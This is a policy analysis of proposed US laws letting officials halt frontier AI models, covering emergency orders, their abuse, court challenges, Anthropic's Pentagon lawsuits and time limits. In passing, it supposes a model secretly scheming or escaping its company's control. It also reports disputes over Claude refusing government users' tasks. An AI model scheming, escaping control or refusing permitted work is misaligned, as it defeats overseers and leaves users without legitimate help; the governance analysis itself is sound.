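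SAFE's sponsors describe an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Unlike FRONTIER's definition, this wording seems to require that the danger itself be imminent. SAFE's ordinary safety standards are separate from this power, and the government would write them later.

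Hashim and colleagues report that under SAFE, the Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. They object to the delay because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay also matters for state control, because for those 18 months officials would have the power that depends most on their own judgment, without most of the rules that might guide it.

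### What officials may order

An order under the July FRONTIER text can suspend or restrict all or part of a lab's work on a model. It can apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", or to particular purposes or means of access, and it can depend on whether certain safeguards are in place.

This precision is useful because a narrow order does less damage than a complete ban. The Secretary could stop a model from helping to train its successor while still letting safety researchers study it. But the same wording would also let the Secretary bar everyone except people on a government list from using a model. Lutnick did roughly this with Mythos 5 for four days in June. An order could also exclude a single research team or customer if the Secretary claimed that they were the source of the danger.

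Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model that the lab trains "in substantial part" on its outputs. Without this rule, a lab could slightly retrain a dangerous model, rename it and carry on. But labs now use their models to generate training data and help build the next generation, so an order against one model could block many of its successors, including safe ones. Congress could exempt a successor once tests show that it does not pose the same danger.

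The Secretary must lift an order once the lab has met its conditions or the work would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. This duty is a good protection against unrelated demands. In principle, a lab that had fixed the danger could ignore a demand for a favour, but the Secretary decides whether the danger has gone, which weakens the protection.

The July text has no list of forbidden demands. Such a list could bar officials from asking a lab to change a model's political views, hand over shares in the company, supply the military, or give privileged access to anyone other than testers. A determined official could still describe some of these as safety measures, for example by calling it "monitoring" to send all of a model's conversations to an intelligence agency. But a list would make it easier for a lab's lawyers, or a junior official, to recognize and refuse an improper request.

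SAFE includes the strongest powers over internal work. Under it, CAISI could make a company specify and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues believe this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

These provisions address the danger that FRONTIER's list leaves out, but they come close to government direction. "Inputs" could include computing power, data and perhaps researchers. If CAISI used one formula for every frontier lab, the result would resemble the compute shares that the AI Futures Project proposed. If it agreed separate limits with each company, it could slow one lab while letting another advance, and the public might never learn why. Similarly, the phrase about human oversight could mean that a person must approve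 each new training run, which is easy to check, or it could let officials redesign a lab's whole research process.

### Closing the other routes

To stop officials from turning to a different law, the July text makes the emergency section the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a lab's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground is unenforceable, and the lab can sue. A president who relied on inherent powers would be in the same weak legal position as Truman when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

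The clause applies only to officials who give this reason. Officials could probably argue that the June export controls and the Pentagon's designation fell outside it, since the first concerned foreign spies and the second a supplier's reliability. It also would not cover an official who claimed that a danger was serious but not imminent. An official who cited an emergency would have to follow the strict rules, but could try to avoid them by giving a weaker or vaguer reason and using the older laws.

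Congress could instead base the clause on an action's effect, for example by barring federal officials from stopping or restricting a lab's internal use of a model, for any reason, except under this law. That would be too broad, because a judge might need to stop a lab from training on stolen data, and the government has good reasons to keep a model from a foreign spy. A compromise would allow rules that apply to businesses generally but forbid orders aimed at a single lab. Officials would then be tempted to write a "general" rule that fit only one company.

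An exclusivity clause would do little to limit informal requests. The government's request to limit GPT-5.6 had no legal force, so declaring such requests unenforceable would have changed nothing. A law could instead require officials to publish any request to delay or restrict a model. OpenAI could still agree to a request, but the public would know what the government had asked for.

States could also create an approval power. The July text would have stopped them from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says this was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The ban on state audit rules would also have covered any requirement, based on catastrophic risks, to get approval before training or release. None of the three current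 bills overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

This gives the public some protection if a federal agency is weak or too friendly with the labs. It also means a carefully limited federal power could exist beside a much less limited one in California, where several of the leading labs are based. For a lab worried about political pressure, California's government might be the bigger problem.

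### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment

Most of these choices are about whether the law should use fixed rules or let someone judge each case. The 10²⁶ threshold is a fixed rule that everyone can understand, and an official who applied it to one company and not another would be easy to catch. But training computation is a poor measure of danger. The threshold treats a model that can design a virus the same as one trained only to write poetry, if both took the same amount of computation to train.

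Judging each case fits the danger much better than simple rules do, because evaluators can look at what a model does, how the lab guards it and what the lab wants to use it for. But the AI Futures Project concedes that it holds up less well than simple rules when the government is malicious or incompetent.

The method of combining risk estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose the law lets the government stop a model if the chance of a catastrophe in the next three months is above 1%. Five assessors give estimates of 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.5% and 4%. The government can stop the model if it uses the average, which is 1.4%, but not if it uses the median, which is 0.8%. If officials can choose between the two after seeing the estimates, they can choose the result without asking any assessor to lie. They could also do this by choosing which assessors to invite or whose estimates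 count for more. The law should settle the formula, the selection of assessors and the weight each one gets in advance, though no formula will help if every assessor depends on the same official for work.

In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, FRONTIER supporter Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, says AI moves too fast for lawmakers to write perfect rules and freeze them. Freedman would instead rely on competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. This avoids giving all the judgment to one official, but the verifiers still need a standard to apply.

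The July text gives assessors a very loose standard. A lab must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh what remains. One assessor might think faster cancer research justifies a small risk of disaster, and another might think almost nothing could. But a bad assessment doesn't by itself allow the Secretary to stop the model, since that requires an imminent catastrophic risk. It is sensible to let loose judgments lead to reports and recommended fixes while applying a stricter test to the power to stop work.

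SAFE also makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. An official can't use this to bargain with a lab before a model is ready. But a lab might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and the liability standard would still need careful drafting. The Institute for Security and Technology says another blueprint reduces liability to a single principle, and that the rest of the system depends on making that principle workable.

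A law could reasonably set fixed rules for who is covered and what officials may order, and leave officials to judge whether a danger exists. They can't avoid judging danger, because nobody has a reliable formula for it, but they need much less discretion over which companies to inspect or what to ask of them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for deciding whom to regulate by looking at features of the company, such as its spending on AI research, instead of the computation used to train each model. Newer models get much of their ability from methods that a count of training operations measures badly, such as thinking for longer before they answer. Many risks, including theft of a model's weights and failures during internal use, also depend on how well the company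 secures its models and who supervises them.

This approach has clear advantages for internal work. Kwon and Casper showed how hard it is to say when a model that a lab retrains every day has become a new one. A regulator that supervises the whole company can act without answering that question. Small companies would also know that the law doesn't apply to them, whatever model they train. Officials would have far fewer chances to demand favours if a company needed approval for its safety practices once a year than if it needed approval for each checkpoint.

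But supervision of a company has a less natural boundary than supervision of a model. An inspector responsible for "governance" might take an interest in the board, hiring or which customers the lab accepts. These can all affect safety, but they are also ways to control a business. The yearly approval would also give the government much more leverage than approval of a single model, because refusing it could stop everything the lab does.

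A spending test can also miss dangers, because a small team might steal a powerful model or train a cheap one on the outputs of an expensive one. The July FRONTIER text partly avoids this by combining the two approaches. It uses computation to decide which companies fall under the law, uses revenue and spending to decide how heavy their duties are, and names particular models in its emergency orders. Congress could keep that structure, applying security and reporting rules to whole companies but allowing officials to stop only specific uses of specific models.

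### A narrow mandate, and how to abuse it

A narrow approval law for internal models might, in plain words, look like this:

1. The law applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only Congress may lower that number.
2. The company must get approval before a new model helps to build other models. The agency has to answer by a fixed date, and silence counts as approval.
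3. The agency may refuse only if it finds in writing that this use will probably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, within 90 days. The cause must be a weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping the company's control.
4. The agency must use tests that it published before the company applied, and must treat models with similar results in the same way.
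5. It may stop only the use that creates the danger, and must allow that use once the company has fixed the problem.
6. It may not ask for anything else, including changes to the model's opinions, shares, contracts, or a say over customers and staff.
7. No other federal official may stop the same use through an order aimed at one company.
8. Officials must record every contact with the company about its application, and someone outside the agency must read the record.

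Suppose an official wants to punish a lab whose chief executive has criticized the president. The easiest method is to choose a test that the lab's model will fail. Clause 4 makes this difficult, because competitors' models would probably fail it too. The clause would have helped Anthropic in June, when it found that much weaker models could produce the same exploit as Fable 5. But the protection is weakest for the most advanced model in the world, which may have no competitor with similar results to compare it with.

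The official could instead exaggerate the danger. Requiring "probably" and "within 90 days" makes this harder than requiring "foreseeable and material", because the official would have to predict a specific disaster in the near future. If the date passed without one, the prediction would look foolish, though the official could claim that the order had prevented the disaster, and nobody could prove otherwise.

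A strict test can also force honest officials to approve a model that may be dangerous. Suppose they believe there's a 30% chance that a model is secretly scheming, and that it would need a year to do serious harm. Clause 3 would require them to approve it, even though most people would probably want them to refuse. If Congress lowered the required probability to 10% and extended the period to two years, the agency could stop this model, but it could also stop many harmless ones, and a dishonest official would have much more room to abuse the power.

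Labs could abuse the mandate too. A lab might get approval for one model and then retrain it a little every day until it was far more capable. To prevent this, the law would need to require a new application whenever the model's test scores rose by a certain amount, but that would give the lab a reason to keep those scores low. A lab might also claim that a model was only writing ordinary software, even though the software was part of the next training run.

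Clause 7 still allows the government to arrest a spy or enforce a rule that applies to every company. An official could therefore write a rule for all labs with, for instance, a certain number of foreign researchers and a certain type of data centre, knowing that only one lab fits. A court could look at how many companies the rule affects, but a rule that affects only one company is sometimes justified because only that company has the dangerous model.

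The hardest abuse to prevent is informal pressure. An official might phone the lab to say that its application is going well, and mention that the White House would be grateful if it dropped a certain customer. Clause 6 forbids this and clause 8 requires the official to record it, but an official willing to break clause 6 will probably break clause 8 too. The lab could refuse, but the agency might then retaliate with a finding of danger. Whether the lab would take that risk depends largely on how quickly someone outside the agency could review and overturn the finding.

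## Can courts check decisions made in secret and at speed?

If an agency wrongly finds that a model is dangerous, the lab can ask a federal judge to overturn the finding. Federal judges serve for life and don't work for the president, so they can resist political pressure better than anyone inside the agency. But a ruling is of little use if the model is already out of date, and some decisions never reach a judge.

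### What a judge asks

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs most federal agencies, a judge decides whether the agency acted lawfully and wouldn't normally decide whether a model is dangerous. If the Commerce Department ordered a lab to stop using a new model internally, the lab's lawyers could challenge the order on four grounds.

Challengers could argue that Congress never gave the department this authority. That argument has become stronger since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Challengers could also argue that the department skipped a required step, such as giving the lab notice or putting its findings in writing.

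A lab will have a harder time challenging the agency's evidence. A judge can overturn a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency considered factors Congress didn't want it to, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. But the judge usually looks only at the documents the agency had at the time, and the lab has to prove the flaw. So an agency can win on thin but plausible evidence, even if the judge would have decided differently.

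Finally, the lab could argue that the order violated the Constitution, for example because officials were punishing it for criticizing them. The lab would then have to show that its criticism was protected speech, that the order would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the criticism was a substantial reason for the order. If it did, the government would have to prove that it would have issued the order anyway.

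A lab that wins in court may face the same order again, because a judge who finds the agency's explanation inadequate often sends the decision back, and the agency can reissue it with better reasons. The Act also doesn't let the lab claim damages, so a lab that wins after six months usually can't recover the sales it lost in that time.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic had to sue the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges to a section 4713 designation. A challenge to a section 3252 designation starts in an ordinary district court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March 2026.

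In California, Judge Rita Lin took 17 days to suspend the section 3252 designation, along with the president's instruction to federal agencies and Defense Secretary Hegseth's wider ban. The injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. But it agreed to speed up the case, and it heard arguments on 19 May and twice asked for more written submissions. Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company on 25 September.

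The two courts considered largely the same events:

| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Did the law allow it? | No, Anthropic didn't meet section 3252's definition of a risk | Yes, section 4713 covered the risk |
| Was there enough evidence? | No, and the government's own conduct contradicted its claims | Yes, "ample support" |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
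| Did it punish speech? | Yes | No, it was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

The two statutes are worded differently, which explains part of the disagreement. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas noted in the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation.

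Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. The objection matters to other labs because they all train their models to refuse some requests, so a broad reading of "manipulate" could make almost any frontier model a supply-chain risk.

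Lin gave the refusals much less weight. The government's lawyers had repeatedly cited a 2025 refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nothing suggested that Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even carelessly.

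The two rulings are hard to reconcile on speech. Lin had unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the Pentagon wrote in its memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing gives the D.C. Circuit's account some support, though, because Hegseth first threatened the designation over the contract term, two days before Anthropic publicly refused that term. But Anthropic had been airing its views since January, so the timing doesn't settle what the motive was.

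Few labs would have evidence this good. An official who delayed an approval as punishment would probably not announce the reason on social media.

Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse predicts that the full court will agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that sided with the executive. Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the California ruling too.

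### Seventeen days or two hundred

In California, Anthropic won its first relief after 17 days and got a final judgment after 171 days. In Washington, the court left the designation in force after 30 days and ruled against Anthropic after 200 days. By early December, the dispute had been in court for almost nine months.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days later. The Washington case lasted more than three times as long as this gap between two of the company's most important models. If the case had been about permission to use Mythos Preview internally, even a complete victory would have come long after Anthropic had a better model.

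A fast injunction would also have achieved little against the June restrictions, which lasted 18 days for Fable 5 and 13 days for GPT-5.6. A hold can give an official leverage over a lab even if the government would lose in court. In the earlier invented example, where a hold costs a lab $20 million a day, the lab would lose $340 million if it waited 17 days for a judge and $4 billion if it waited 200.

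### Deference and secret evidence

Judges are reluctant to overrule officials on national security, because they can't easily check a prediction about an enemy and don't want to be responsible if it comes true. On 8 April, for example, the D.C. Circuit declined to block the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets vital technology during a war.

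A dispute over an internal model might look even more one-sided. The lab would be asking to resume its research a few weeks earlier, and the government would be warning of mass deaths. Most judges would probably leave the order in place while they considered the case.

Courts defer to the government only up to a point. Lin accepted that the government was owed deference, but still compared officials' claims with their conduct, including their contradictory threats in February and the contract talks that continued after the ban. None of that conduct fitted a real fear of sabotage. Some of the evidence was in private emails that the government had to file with the court. A lawsuit can therefore expose what officials did, even if it is too slow to prevent it.

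Classified evidence makes comparisons like Lin's harder. A judge can read it privately, but the lab may not be able to see or answer it. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Obama's order to sell its wind farms near a navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence against it, but not the classified evidence. Judges sometimes avoid the problem, as the Supreme Court did in 2025 when it upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership without relying on the classified material the government had submitted.

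Secrecy could prevent AI labs from making the most useful kind of rebuttal, which is to repeat the test. Anthropic could answer the claims about Fable 5 because it knew what Amazon's researchers had done and could try the same thing on other models. But a lab that disputed its score on the June order's classified benchmark might be unable to repeat the test in front of a judge.

One remedy is to let a lawyer or engineer with a security clearance see the evidence on the lab's behalf. Anthropic already had a top-secret clearance for its government work, so this would be practical for at least some labs. A new lab with no government contracts would find it harder.

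### The export-control exemption

Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, are among the hardest government decisions to challenge. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the US Code exempts the government's functions under the main part of the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption covers the usual duties to consult the public on new rules and hold formal hearings, as well as the chapter on judicial review, which contains the "arbitrary and capricious" test.

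A lab therefore can't bring the ordinary claim that the Commerce Department's evidence was weak or that its explanation made no sense. It can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. That last argument rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged export restrictions the department had imposed over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit required the company to show an extreme legal error and refused to suspend the restrictions.

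In an ordinary lawsuit over Fable 5, the doubt about whether export law covers remote access to a model would have been a strong argument for Anthropic. Under the exemption, Anthropic would have had to show that the department's reading of the law was clearly impossible. The finding that weaker models could produce the same exploit would have helped even less, because it concerns the quality of the evidence.

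The exemption also gives officials a reason to use export controls instead of a new approval law that protects labs better. The Center for American Progress proposes guaranteeing labs access to the courts whichever law officials use. To do that, Congress would have to override section 4821 for AI models.

### When there is nothing to appeal

An informal request is even harder to challenge. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a court can normally review an agency's action only if the action completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The White House's request to limit GPT-5.6 had no legal consequences, so if OpenAI had sued, government lawyers could have told the judge that the company was free to launch.

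The Constitution offers a possible way around this. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, of pressing insurers and banks to stop working with it. It said she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that the state would be less interested in their other violations if they cut ties with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the allegations, if true, amounted to a First Amendment violation. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not use threats to suppress speech, even by pressuring a third party.

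The *Vullo* decision could help a lab if an official linked an approval to the lab's public statements or to the political content of its model's answers. Lin cited it when she rejected the government's argument that a contract dispute couldn't involve protected speech. But the decision wouldn't prohibit improper requests that don't suppress speech, such as an official using a delay to get cheap computing power. It didn't lead to compensation for the gun group either, because a lower court later decided that Vullo was immune from damages.

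Proving that a request was a threat is also hard. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a case about officials' requests to social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the requests, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. OpenAI's public statement about the government's request would be useful evidence, but the company also called the arrangement voluntary.

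Many labs wouldn't sue even with a good case. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in two courts but settled the June export controls by negotiation. That makes sense, because Anthropic could do without the Pentagon as a customer, while the Commerce Department could stop it from serving any customers. A lab that needed approval for each internal model and sued over one decision would still need the same officials to approve its next model.

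Even the Pentagon case was frightening for Anthropic, although the company had other income. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the government's actions, and it estimated that those actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

### Is a hold on a model a restraint on speech?

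A lab might get stronger protection if stopping a model counted as a "prior restraint", where the government prevents speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025) examine this argument in detail in *Governing AI R&D*. They want the government to be able to restrict dangerous AI, so they look for rules that would survive in court.

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. If the government classified AI research and banned its publication, that would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The Supreme Court was similarly demanding in 1971, when it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Requiring approval to train or release models would be an administrative prior restraint, which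 they expect courts to allow if the procedure is fair.

Either argument requires the lab to show that the government is restricting speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. Their main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a graduate student in the 1990s. The government treated encryption software as a weapon, so Bernstein needed a licence to publish it. A district court and then a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment, because cryptographers use source code (the version of a program that people write and read) to explain ideas to each other.

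The Bernstein case gives a lab weak legal support. The appeals court withdrew its ruling in order to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so there was never a binding decision. Mark and Scher read the panel as denying that object code, the version a computer runs, is speech, but the panel expressed no opinion on that. Weights are even further from ordinary speech than object code, since they consist of billions of numbers that no one can read. Still, the argument that weights are speech isn't hopeless, because researchers learn from each other's published weights.

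Calling something speech doesn't always protect it, either. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld a ban on posting it, because the ban targeted what the program did. A government that stopped a model from writing cyberattacks could make the same argument.

If a court treated an approval system as a restraint on speech, the agency might have to meet the standards of *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship law and set conditions for any such system. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected, must quickly either license it or go to court, and may hold it back only for a short, fixed period before a judge decides. The court must also reach its final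 decision promptly.

These conditions would solve many of these problems, because the government would have to sue and would gain nothing by stalling. But courts might not apply them to AI models. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system doesn't have to meet all of them if it doesn't depend on what applicants want to say. An agency could argue that it reviews models for danger, not for the views in their output.

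The protection gets weaker the further a restriction moves from publication:

| Precedent | Published research and source code | Weights | Unpublished internal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* | The best case for protection, though not binding | Doubtful | Little help, since running a model isn't publishing it |
| *Freedman* | Helps if approval depends on content | Helps only if weights count as speech | Probably no help |
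| *Vullo* | Helps if officials use threats to suppress speech | The same | The same |

*Vullo* could apply most broadly inside a lab because it depends on whether officials are trying to suppress speech, whatever product or activity they restrict. A lab could use it if officials stopped a secret training run because the lab's chief executive had criticized the president. A demand to change the political slant of a model's output would also be open to challenge because, according to Mark and Scher, the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create. An ordinary safety order about internal research would raise few free-speech problems.

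Mark and Scher consider administrative procedure a bigger obstacle to approval than free speech, because agencies work slowly and AI changes quickly. They also advise regulators to define when a lab becomes entitled to develop a model. Licence holders usually have a right to a fair procedure before officials take their licence away, but applicants often have no such right.

### Hearings and appeals in the bills

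The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a detailed procedure for challenging an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce has to justify the order at an expedited hearing, as the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan emphasizes. The hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department, before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses. The Secretary only has to show "adequate evidence", which the bill doesn't define. In court, the lab would have to show that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

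| | FRONTIER, July text | Section 4713 | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The Secretary in the department's hearing; the lab in court | The lab | The lab |
| First hearing | Decision within 30 days of the lab's request | A chance to respond beforehand, or afterwards if urgent | No formal hearing required |
| Court | The federal district court in Washington | The D.C. Circuit | A district court, on very limited grounds |
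| Does the order stand meanwhile? | Yes, unless a judge suspends a final order | Yes, unless the court suspends it | Yes, unless a judge suspends it |

The biggest weakness in the July text is that no court may review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary instead lets the provisional order expire after 45 days, the lab never gets to challenge it in court. An official could therefore delay a model for six weeks without defending the decision to a judge.

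The text that the U.S. House of Representatives published makes a narrow exception for claims that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A lab that accepted that the law was constitutional but said officials had used it to punish criticism might not qualify. But judges dislike reading a statute as barring constitutional claims, so they might interpret the exception generously.

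Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order and the lab asks for a hearing the next day. The department could take until day 31 to rule, and the Secretary could issue a final order as late as day 38. If the lab sued that day and a judge acted as quickly as Lin did in March, the lab would get relief on day 55. At $20 million a day, the delay would cost it $1.1 billion.

The lab also couldn't safely ignore the order and argue later that it was invalid, because the bill forbids judges to reconsider a final order's validity when the government sues to enforce it. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

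If officials don't answer a lab waiting for approval under the MONITOR Act, there might be no decision for a judge to review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the lab could ask a judge to end an unreasonable delay, but judges usually give agencies a lot of time and then order them only to decide, not to approve. Treating silence as approval would solve this, because an agency that wanted to stop a model would have to issue a refusal that the lab could challenge.

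Congress could improve on the July text by letting a judge suspend a provisional order and by keeping the burden of proof on the government in court. But a judge might wrongly release a model that was about to escape or help someone build a weapon. As a compromise, Congress could let the Secretary stop the model immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within, say, 14 days. Federal courts already use roughly that limit for emergency orders they issue without hearing the other side.

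A judge with two weeks and no technical training might simply trust the government's experts. The court that authorizes secret surveillance for intelligence purposes is a discouraging precedent, since it approved over 99% of the government's applications in its first three decades. But that court normally heard only from the government, while a lab would be there to object and could bring its own experts.

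## Do deadlines and expiry dates keep the power temporary?

A time limit can protect a lab without a lawsuit, because the government's power runs out unless somebody acts to keep it. A law on internal AI work could include three kinds of limit:

- **A decision deadline** limits how long an agency may take to answer a lab. It stops officials from holding up a model by doing nothing. They can get around it by calling the application incomplete, asking for more information or issuing a hasty refusal on the last day.
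- **An expiry date on each order** stops an order from outlasting the danger because nobody remembered to lift it. Officials can get around it by renewing the order or writing a slightly different one.
- **A sunset clause** ends the law itself on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so that an emergency power doesn't become permanent by default. Legislators can defeat it by renewing the law without much thought, and a president can defeat it by switching to another law.

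The July text of the FRONTIER Act has deadlines and expiry dates but no sunset clause.

### How long could FRONTIER stop a model?

In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order, which requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, lasts 90. The Secretary of Commerce may renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The text sets no limit on the number of renewals.

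To hold a model for a full year, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. With only two renewals, the hold would end by day 315 (45 + 3 × 90). A third would extend it to as late as day 405 (45 + 4 × 90). This would require four written findings. The Secretary would have to publish each one, perhaps with redactions, and send it to Congress within three days, so a year-long hold would be hard to keep quiet. The lab could also challenge each one in court.

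The government also loses its order if it acts too late. A lab has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary can't issue a final order before that decision, and can issue one only while the provisional order is in force. If the decision isn't ready by day 45, the provisional order lapses and no final order can follow. The Secretary can't then issue another provisional order against the same work unless the facts are materially different.

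But a lab that keeps training its models will soon produce different facts, such as a higher score on a cyberattack test. An official could use them to justify another 45-day provisional order, which the lab could hardly challenge in court unless a final order followed. Congress would get a copy, but the public might not hear about the order because the Secretary only has to publish final ones.

Even one provisional order is long by this industry's standards. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, a model of similar ability, to the public 30 days later. If the Secretary had served a provisional order on Anthropic on 9 June, the order could have lasted until 24 July, about two weeks after OpenAI's launch. A 90-day final order is longer than the 63 days between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its release of Fable 5. By comparison, a 2026 *Order*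 from a federal court explains that federal judges can extend their 14-day emergency orders by another 14 days for good cause.

### Seven 90-day orders for one power plant

The Federal Power Act already lets the US energy secretary order power plants to run for up to 90 days during an emergency, according to Industrial Info's *Feds Extend Order to Keep Michigan Coal Plant Running*. These orders can be renewed.

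The utility Consumers Energy planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan on 31 May 2025. Days before, the U.S. Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay open for 90 days. The department's *DOE Order No. 202-26-39* (August 2026) lists five earlier orders to keep it open. A seventh order runs until 12 February 2027, according to the department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). By then, orders lasting about three months each will have kept the plant open for more than 20 months past its planned closing date.

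POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* reports that the department justified its extensions by citing grid alerts on at least 40 of 69 days in the summer of 2025 and a forecast that the region would be short of 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and 8.2 gigawatts by 2030. The alerts are good evidence of a strained grid. But a forecast for 2030 could support one 90-day order after another for years, so having to justify each order did little to keep them temporary. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) concludes that using emergency orders to override planned closures departs significantly from past practice and has a shaky legal basis.

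Courts were slow to examine the orders. The first hearing took place on 15 May 2026, almost a year after the first Campbell order (Rives, 2026). It concerned that order, which had expired nine months earlier. The judges appeared sceptical of it (Farah, 2026, *Judges question coal plant emergency orders*), but the department issued the next order three days later. Michigan's attorney general had to contest the renewals separately, with a filing of about 90 pages against the fourth order and another against the fifth (Nessel, *Request for Intervention, Rehearing, and Stay*). Even if the state wins, customers across the Midwest will still have to pay for running the plant, up to $180 million by March 2026, according to Danis (2026) in *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act*.

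A lab could have the same trouble under FRONTIER. It would have the right to challenge each renewal, but it might have to sue again every 90 days.

The energy secretary has used the same power for some short orders. In June 2026, Duke Energy got one that lasted 30 hours, and in September PJM, a company that runs a large regional grid, got one for two days. Both companies had asked for the orders, and everyone can see when a power shortage is over. The danger from an AI model usually has no such end. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon will still be able to do so after 90 days, and an honest official might have to keep renewing the order until the lab improved its safeguards. So a long series of renewals wouldn't by itself prove abuse, and a dishonest official could give the same reason for renewals that weren't justified.

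### What happens if the agency is late?

If a lab needs approval before it can proceed, the law has to specify what happens when the agency misses its deadline. The framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which the Institute for Security and Technology examined, would settle this in the lab's favour. Under it, CAISI could only recommend changes to a model, and if it ran out of time, for instance because it lacked staff or hardware, the lab could release the model "without penalty".

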